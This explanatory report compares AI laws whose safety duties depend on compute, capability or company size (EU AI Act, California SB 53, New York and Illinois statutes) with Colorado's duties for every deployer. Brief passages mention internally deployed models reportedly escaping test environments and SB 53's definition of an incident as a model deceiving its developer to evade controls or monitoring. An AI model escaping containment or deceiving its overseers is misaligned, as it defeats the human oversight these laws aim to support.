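# Capability-triggered versus unconditional safety duties in AI regulation

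## What is the difference between a triggered safety duty and an unconditional one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws impose duties on organisations that build or use AI systems. An organisation may have to test a system, publish a plan for managing its risks, report accidents, or tell people that software helped to decide their case. Some of these duties are triggered, meaning that they apply only above a threshold. For example, a company might have to file safety reports only once it has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing. An unconditional duty, also called a baseline duty, applies to everyone who carries out the regulated activity, regardless of the organisation's size or how capable its software is.

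Both designs sort organisations by role. A developer trains or substantially modifies a model, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own activities. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". In the Act's definitions, as reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops a system or model (or has one developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is any person or body using a system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. One firm can be both, as when a bank builds credit-scoring software for its own use.

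The threshold that triggers a duty is usually an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is a total, not a speed, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶, the figure in California's law on the most powerful models, would take about ten thousand of those chips a year.

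A threshold based on training compute must define which training counts. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour), according to the text on Counsel Stack. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and someone would have to recalculate the total each time.

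### What a trigger can measure

The fullest comparison of thresholds is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in September 2024. It defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. We can call the quantity the trigger and the value the cutoff. Under a rule of "10²⁶ FLOP of training compute", training compute is the trigger and 10²⁶ is the cutoff. Either can be wrong independently of the other, and the report says laws should provide for both updating an outdated cutoff and replacing a poor trigger.

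A safety duty can be triggered by properties of the developer, the cost of building a model, properties of the model itself, or the model's impact. How a model is used should be a separate category, since many AI laws depend on that alone.

| What the trigger measures | Example | When anyone can tell | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to training | 10²⁶ FLOP, or $100 million spent on compute | Before training, as an estimate | A poor guide to how people will use the model |
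| Tested capability | A score on finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Disagreement over which tests to trust |
| The company | Revenue above $500 million, or $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Before training | Small firms can build powerful models |
| Reach | 45 million monthly users, the EU's line for very large online platforms | After release | Developers of freely downloadable models may not know their user numbers |
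| Use | Decisions on hiring, lending or medical care | When a deployer adopts the system | Harm can arise before anyone deploys the system |

The third column matters because nobody can obey a duty before learning that it applies. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules on training data, which are hard to follow if a developer learns only after release that it has crossed the threshold. They also ask whether outsiders can check the measurement. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies judge for themselves whether it applied to them, which led to widespread "null compliance", where outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent company was exempt or ignoring the rule.

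A capability-triggered duty depends on what a model can do, as measured by tests or approximated by training compute. Tested capability is the trigger closest to what lawmakers worry about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use it in their voluntary safety frameworks, which call for stronger security and tighter controls on release when tests find a dangerous capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that regulators have used training compute as a proxy for capability.

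Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give two reasons not to rely on tests for dangerous properties. Experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, especially during training. A company also has a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one would bring it under regulation. Both problems are smaller with compute, so several groups of researchers would use it as an inexpensive first screen, followed by closer examination. Heim and Koessler (2024) considered compute the most suitable metric then available for this purpose. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) were more guarded, recommending it as a filter "if training compute thresholds are used at all".

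A capability cutoff can also rise as the field advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Legislatures don't have to update this cutoff, but a company's status depends partly on what its rivals release.

The sources disagree less about company triggers than they appear to. Bommasani and colleagues warn against customary measures such as headcount, because some leading AI developers employ relatively few people, while a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the company to be the target, but their example trigger is spending $1 billion a year on research towards broadly capable AI, which an airline or a supermarket chain would not meet. California settled on gross revenue, but only as a second test for developers already above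 the compute threshold. Legislators raised the revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes made in response to the bill's opponents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

### Whom a duty binds, and how much it demands

How widely an AI law applies is separate from how much it demands, though debates often treat narrow rules as light and broad rules as heavy. All four combinations exist, at least on paper. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost over $100 million in compute, but their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and been liable for damages if they failed. Its successor, SB 53, is about as narrow but much lighter, requiring mainly plans and disclosures. The advocacy group ARI complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*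 that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

The burden that broad rules impose varies just as much. The AI Act required every provider and deployer to ensure that their staff understood AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still covered all of them but required only that they take measures to support such understanding, on the ground that a strict version did not suit every organisation. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, was both broad and burdensome. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have required developers, distributors and users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that might materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan or medical care.

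The Texas bill exempted small businesses, so it was not quite unconditional. No duty is completely unconditional, because every rule has to define the activity it covers. The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes a person using a chatbot at home, and a law on lending software binds only lenders. "Unconditional" means that the duty does not depend on size or model power. A legislature can still define the activity so narrowly that the duty covers few people.

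A single duty can also require more of some people than of others. One example is reasonable care, the ordinary test of negligence in American law. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs $50,000 and removes a risk entirely. A clinic whose software has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, so it may skip the precaution. A laboratory with a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 billion loss would prevent $100,000, so it must take the precaution. The same rule applies to both, with no cutoff between them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat training compute as one indicator of how foreseeable a harm was. Compute would then help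 determine how much care a developer owed, but not whether it owed any.

### A clinic and a laboratory

Suppose a clinic in Denver with twelve staff has bought a small model that ranks patients' messages by urgency. The vendor trained the model with 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of California's cutoff. Suppose also that a laboratory in San Francisco with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratory has not released the model, but its engineers use it to write code and run experiments.

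Under a triggered law such as SB 53, the clinic has no duties because it did not develop the model, and the model is far too small. The laboratory is above both the compute and revenue cutoffs, so it must publish a yearly framework for handling catastrophic risk that covers internal use of its models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Making the model available to others is a further trigger, and only then must the laboratory publish a report on the model itself.

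Exemptions aside, the main duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect in January 2027, are unconditional. The bill has no cutoff for compute or company size. If a clinic uses software to rank patients and the ranking materially influences who receives care, the clinic must tell patients beforehand that it uses such software. When a decision goes against a patient, the clinic has thirty days to explain in plain language what part the software played. On request, it must also offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. It must keep records for three years. A laboratory that builds a far more powerful model only for internal use has no duties under the bill, because the definition of a developer excludes those who build a system for internal purposes and do not offer it to others for decisions about people. If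 the laboratory began using the model to rank job applicants in Colorado, it would become a deployer, like the clinic, whatever the model's size.

Most clinics are "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and the Colorado General Assembly exempted covered entities from nearly all of these duties. For the triage model, the clinic would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. The HIPAA exemption does not cover employment decisions, so the clinic would have more duties when it uses software to screen applicants for a receptionist's job than when it uses software to triage patients with chest pain.

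### False positives and false negatives

A scope rule can err by covering a party whose activity is harmless (a false positive) or by exempting one whose activity is dangerous (a false negative).

Suppose the clinic's model consistently underrates heart symptoms in women. A compute trigger would still exempt the clinic, making it a false negative. The laboratory could be a false negative under the use-based rule, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if they emerge at all, are likely to emerge during training, and that a developer might have an unreleased model trade on financial markets. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in 2026 about recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their developers' test environments.

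Both kinds of duty can also produce false positives. The laboratory's huge model might be good at little except forecasting the weather. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the Texas bill as plausibly requiring an impact assessment from a business that had only advertised a job on social media, because the platform's software "decides" who sees the advertisement.

Whether an exemption is an error depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. SB 53 addresses only catastrophic risk. The law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that this means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Given that aim, the law is right to exempt the clinic, which is a false negative only to someone who wanted the law to make medicine safer. Maldonado defends this division of labour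 in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, arguing that frontier laws should govern how companies build the most capable models, and other laws should deal with discrimination or misuse of data where people use AI.

Unless the trigger itself changes, moving its cutoff reduces one error by increasing the other. Heim and Koessler observe that a low compute line covers too much and a high one too little. An unconditional duty is the extreme case, a cutoff of zero, which covers every party within the regulated activity, whether dangerous or harmless. Reducing both errors at once requires a trigger that tracks the danger more closely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. To cover it by compute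 alone, a legislature would have had to set the cutoff low enough to include many larger but weaker models.

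## Which AI laws switch on duties at a level of compute, capability or company size?

By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois had laws that attach safety duties to the most powerful AI models. All of these laws use training compute to identify those models, and the three American states add a revenue cutoff for the heavier duties. None of the laws uses a test score as a cutoff. The EU treats compute only as evidence of capability, and a company may dispute that evidence. The American states require large developers to follow capability thresholds they write themselves.

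| Law | Trigger and cutoff | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language (non-binding guideline) | Transparency, summary of training data, copyright compliance | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Same dates |
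| California SB 53, all frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | Basic report on each released model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, disclose risk assessments | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | California's two cutoffs | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
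| Illinois SB 315 | California's two cutoffs | Close to New York's, with whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | In force |

### The European Union's two tiers

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model has some duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. Neither classification depends on revenue.

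The Act does not give a compute figure for the lower tier, but the European Commission, which enforces the chapter, supplied one in guidelines of July 2025. A model counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission had suggested 10²² in an earlier working paper. Even the higher figure is low, since ten of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example would reach it in about a year. The figure is also not a strict cutoff. A Commission spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that a model above it is "indicatively" general-purpose, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes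 the guidelines as non-binding, though they will guide enforcement.

Duties in this tier mainly concern transparency and copyright. Developers can be exempt from some of them if their models meet the conditions listed in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*: a free and open-source licence, no charge, and public access to the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

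A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For example, a bank that adapts a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP becomes a provider only if its own training uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not take on every duty for a small change. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines substitute a cutoff that depends on whether the original model carries systemic risk, according to the news site PPC Land.

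Because the cutoff is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it is higher for larger models. On a literal reading, a company could use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a provider. A model trained from scratch with that same 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be at nine times the systemic-risk threshold.

The upper tier is the closest any of these laws comes to a capability-triggered duty. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, whether through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society (full definition at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A model falls in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. According to the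 official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute.

A company can rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. A developer planning a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run is over. With the notification, the company can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company must supply the evidence, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the tier. A laboratory with a huge weather-forecasting model could try to make this argument. California's law has no equivalent procedure, although a model that its developer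 never designed for general use would fall outside the law's definition of a foundation model.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must assess whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of models in the tier. The criteria include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and compute, according to *Annex XIII* as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission could use this power on a model like o1-mini. A provider may ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

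The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act but left the 10²⁵ cutoff in place. The official text of July 27, 2026 shows no change to Article 51. The Commission can amend the cutoff without new legislation as algorithms and hardware improve, and must do so when necessary.

Providers in the upper tier must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety and security framework and a report on each model, while those that do not sign must explain how else they intend to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

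### California's two steps

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the same threshold for a federal reporting requirement. President Trump withdrew the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists its threshold as revoked.

*California SB 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Intended compute counts, so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law has no one-third rule for modified models. Its definition depends on the compute that the developer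 itself "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the law does not cover a company that lightly adapts another's frontier model.

A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report giving a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. If a technology giant bought the start-up, their combined revenue would make the start-up a large frontier developer.

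The start-up must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers stolen or altered model weights (the parameters set during training) and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The only incidents that count without actual harm are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

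Large frontier developers have all of these duties and several more. Their framework for managing catastrophic risk must cover ten subjects, including the protection of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. Their release reports must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also give safety staff an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously.

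Revenue matters even more for enforcement. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers, and only the state attorney general can seek it. The start-up must report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. Its main legal risk is being sued by employees for retaliation. New York and Illinois also limit their penalties for these duties to large developers.

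#### How a company's own thresholds become binding

SB 53 lets companies define which capabilities are dangerous. A large developer must explain in its framework what thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and what protections it applies when a model crosses one. The developer must "comply with" the framework, and failing to do so is a violation of the law.

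Suppose a laboratory promises in its framework not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. If the framework were purely voluntary, breaking that promise would mostly damage the company's reputation. Under SB 53, releasing the model without the tests would expose the company to a penalty. Whether the law covers the company depends on compute and revenue, but what the company must do with a particular model depends on a capability trigger it designed itself.

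The company can still change its threshold without the state's approval. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer that expected its next model to cross an inconvenient threshold could raise the threshold first. Having to defend the change in public may deter it, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for frameworks.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents this as a deliberate choice. Companies hold most of the relevant technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The information is meant to help legislators write better rules later. The report considers which companies to cover among the important questions for implementation.

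Legislators also expected the cutoffs to need review. They acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, using criteria similar to those in the 2025 California report, including early notice to companies, simplicity and outside verification. Unlike the European Commission, the department can only recommend new figures, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

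### New York and Illinois

As first passed, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the cost test with the revenue test from California's SB 53 and copied much of the rest of that law.

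Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start once developers know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A first violation can cost a large developer $1 million, and later ones $3 million each. The Act exempts accredited New York universities doing academic AI research and lacks California's whistleblower provisions.

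New York's main addition is a register of large frontier developers. From January 1, 2027, these developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. They must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish the names of those who have filed, and it can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement. The register should reduce the "null compliance" seen under New York's earlier AI rule. The office may also add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new statute.

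Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's two cutoffs, New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties, and the idea of a register, which companies must renew yearly. It also restores whistleblower protection. Registration starts on January 1, 2027, and the duty to have a framework starts a year later.

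Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they be read on its premises and not copied. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version.

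The audit tests compliance with the law's framework section, so an auditor must check whether a company is keeping the commitments in its framework, including the thresholds it set for itself. The auditor does not have to judge whether those commitments are strict enough. This makes it harder for a company to break a commitment quietly, but a company with weak commitments could still pass.

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, and Dunne (2026) describes what looks like a coordinated set, in which California contributes transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. On who is covered, "national standard" fits the texts better than "patchwork" because the definitions are nearly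 word for word the same. A developer that operates in all three states and crosses the cutoffs in one crosses them in all. "Patchwork" does fit the deadlines and filings, which differ by state.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires some developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life and to monitor safety incidents. Under the Act's enforcement decree, these duties apply only to systems that are above 10²⁶ FLOP and also meet conditions on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. When the Act took effect, the science ministry said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the full test.

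### Proposals to move the line

Congress has not replaced Executive Order 14110 with a statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its rules for frontier models closely follow the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's main provisions, as described by the Institute for Law & AI, would require transparency and incident reports and set up a system of independent auditors supervised by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. They would also give the center $100 million a year and turn it into something close to a regulator.

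The draft would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. That would probably suspend the California, New York and Illinois duties on developers. All three state laws already let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. Illinois will recognise a federal standard only if it includes comparable independent audits.

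Meanwhile, state legislatures are still considering AI bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. The most ambitious proposals are in California's AB 1, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026. The bill would rewrite SB 53 and lower its compute cutoff to 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's figure. According to *RTFB*, a close reading by Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, AB 1 would also place evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, as a catastrophic risk. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and the state attorney general is a co-sponsor.

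Senator Josh Becker introduced a more restrictive bill, SB 27, on the same day. It would cap the share of a company's compute that may go to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. State officials could adjust the limits over time. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. Mowshowitz endorses both AB 1 and SB 27, but he expects serious objections to SB 27's main provisions and says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier.

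AB 1 would lower California's compute threshold to the EU's level, while New York's and Illinois's would remain at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would then be above the threshold in California but below it in the other two states. Unlike in the EU, the developer could not ask California to set the presumption aside unless the legislature added a procedure for it.

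## Which AI duties bind every deployer, whatever the model?

Compute cutoffs leave out almost everyone who only uses AI, such as an employer that buys software to rank job applicants. Colorado's legislature has passed two laws for such deployers. The 2024 law imposed heavy duties but exempted small businesses from some of them. Its replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes lighter duties on deployers of every size.

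### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Byte Back (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or age. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general.

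Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments, but only if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and gave consumers any impact assessment the developer had supplied. A 40-person firm that trained a hiring tool on data about its own past hires would have lost the exemption. Even exempt firms had to use reasonable care, notify people and explain adverse decisions.

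The 2024 act never took effect. Polis complained of its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor announced that they wanted to revise it, and the legislature eventually postponed its start to June 30, 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that criticised the act as "excessive State regulation" (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it. Senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1 and gave it final approval on May 12, by 34 votes to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it two days later.

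| Deployer's duty | 2024 act, 50 or more employees | 2024 act, exempt small firms | 2026 act, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
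| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado replaced heavier duties, some of which exempted small firms, with lighter duties for all deployers. Small firms lost little when the exemption ended, because the legislature also repealed the programme and assessments it had excused them from. A ten-person firm even benefits, because the new act does not require reasonable care. The change is bigger for large deployers. A bank with 5,000 employees would have had to check its lending software for bias every year, even if nobody had complained. Under the new act, it must tell rejected applicants about the software, but the applicants have to notice any problem themselves.

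The new act may be broader than the 2024 act in one respect. Marmor and colleagues point out that the 2024 act covered only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The new act covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision about a person, which could include a program that only checks whether a tenant earns three times the rent. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the definition as excluding many systems that don't use machine learning. But the text's exclusions are mostly specific tools, such as calculators, databases and simple spreadsheets, which favours the wider reading. If that reading is right, some firms that the 2024 act would not have covered now have duties.

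### What a deployer must do

A letting agency in Denver with twelve employees, for example, might use software to score rental applicants. A prominent notice or a link on the application page is enough to tell applicants about the software and how to learn more. The agency owes the thirty-day explanation if the score contributed to a rejection, or to terms so much worse than other applicants get that they effectively shut the person out, such as a deposit of six months' rent. On request, the applicant can learn the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data, as far as the developer has passed that information on.

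Suppose the data about an applicant include an eviction that belongs to another person with the same name. The applicant can have the eviction record corrected but not the score, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction. The applicant can also ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the decision. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, here the court record, without simply deferring to the software.

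The agency must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. Regulators could reasonably expect more from a national landlord than from a twelve-person agency, so a deployer's size may affect how much it must do, even without a size cutoff.

A small deployer cannot examine most software itself, so the act requires developers to supply much of the information. They must describe the software's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and must tell deployers about material updates. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot can avoid these duties if the chatbot's usage policy forbids using it for decisions the act covers and nobody markets or configures it for them.

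The act's exemptions depend on the sector and the use. Insurers that follow Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Lenders can rely on the notices that federal credit law requires if these contain the same information. The act doesn't cover advertising, content moderation or fraud prevention, so it avoids the Texas bill's problem with job advertisements on social media.

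California made the opposite trade-off in rules that start on the same day, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. Its privacy regulations bind a business only if it has roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A business that meets any of these thresholds must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn them. The rules also apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. The letting agency would probably have no duties under them, while even a non-profit housing association has to comply with Colorado's rules.

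### Draft rules and a pause in enforcement

Colorado's duties apply only when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Deployers are the first to judge whether it does, so a firm could claim that its staff make the decisions and send no notices. That would repeat the "null compliance" seen under New York's earlier AI rule.

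Weiser's office tried to close this gap with draft rules, filed in August 2026 and revised in October. The October draft presumes material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matched the decision. A deployer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but only the deployer knows how its staff reached a decision. A careful reviewer can leave notes that rebut the presumption, and a deployer that fails to rebut it must give the applicant an explanation and a review, not damages.

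Crenshaw's practical complaints are stronger. The draft would require deployers to identify data sources by name and would presume that they know where a vendor obtained its data. It would also give them fifteen days to list every third party that holds relevant data they do not control. A twelve-person agency could struggle to trace data through its vendors and other third parties. The Chamber wants deployers to identify only their direct source, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups objected to the tight timetable at a hearing on October 26. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

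Colorado's attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules will also implement a separate chatbot law, which requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine, estimate users' ages and have a protocol for responding to suicide risk.

Enforcement will be light at first, and there may initially be none. Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act's duties. Until 2030, he must give violators sixty days to fix any problem he considers curable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. He has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. For the fiscal year in which the act takes effect, the legislature gave his department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. That is very little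 for a law that covers every employer, lender and landlord in the state that uses such software, so compliance will depend heavily on firms' willingness and on public complaints.

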